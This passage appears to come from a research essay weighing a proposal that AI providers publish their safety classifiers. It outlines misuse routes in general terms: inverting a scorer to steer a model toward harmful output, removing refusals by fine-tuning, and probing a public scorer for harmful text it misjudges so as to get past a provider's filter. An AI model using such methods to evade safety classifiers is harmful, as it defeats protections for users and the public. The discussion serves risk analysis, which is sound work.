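Einbinder and colleagues ask model providers to release reliable safety or value classifiers, since not everyone who wants to use their filter can train a classifier. Public scorers would also let outsiders look for errors and give evaluators more independent judges. The proposal doesn't address the possibility that someone will reverse the sign of a classifier's score to steer a model toward harmful output.

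Using a published safety scorer to steer an open-weight model toward harmful output adds little risk, because fine-tuning can already remove the model's refusals and safety classifiers such as Llama Guard are already public. If a model is behind an interface that returns only text, attackers can't use a published scorer to alter individual tokens. The greater risk there is that they could study the scorer and search for harmful text that it rates as safe. If the provider uses the same scorer to guard its own service, attackers can exploit every such mistake to get past that guard. A provider could reduce this risk by releasing a different scorer from the one it relies on.

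The case for releasing a scorer is weaker when it contains expert knowledge. A classifier that separates safe answers from unsafe ones gives an attacker little information, but one trained to recognise which dangerous instructions would work could guide a model toward the correct ones. The same caution applies to a sampler trained to produce harmful answers. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the dataset of text they had filtered out.
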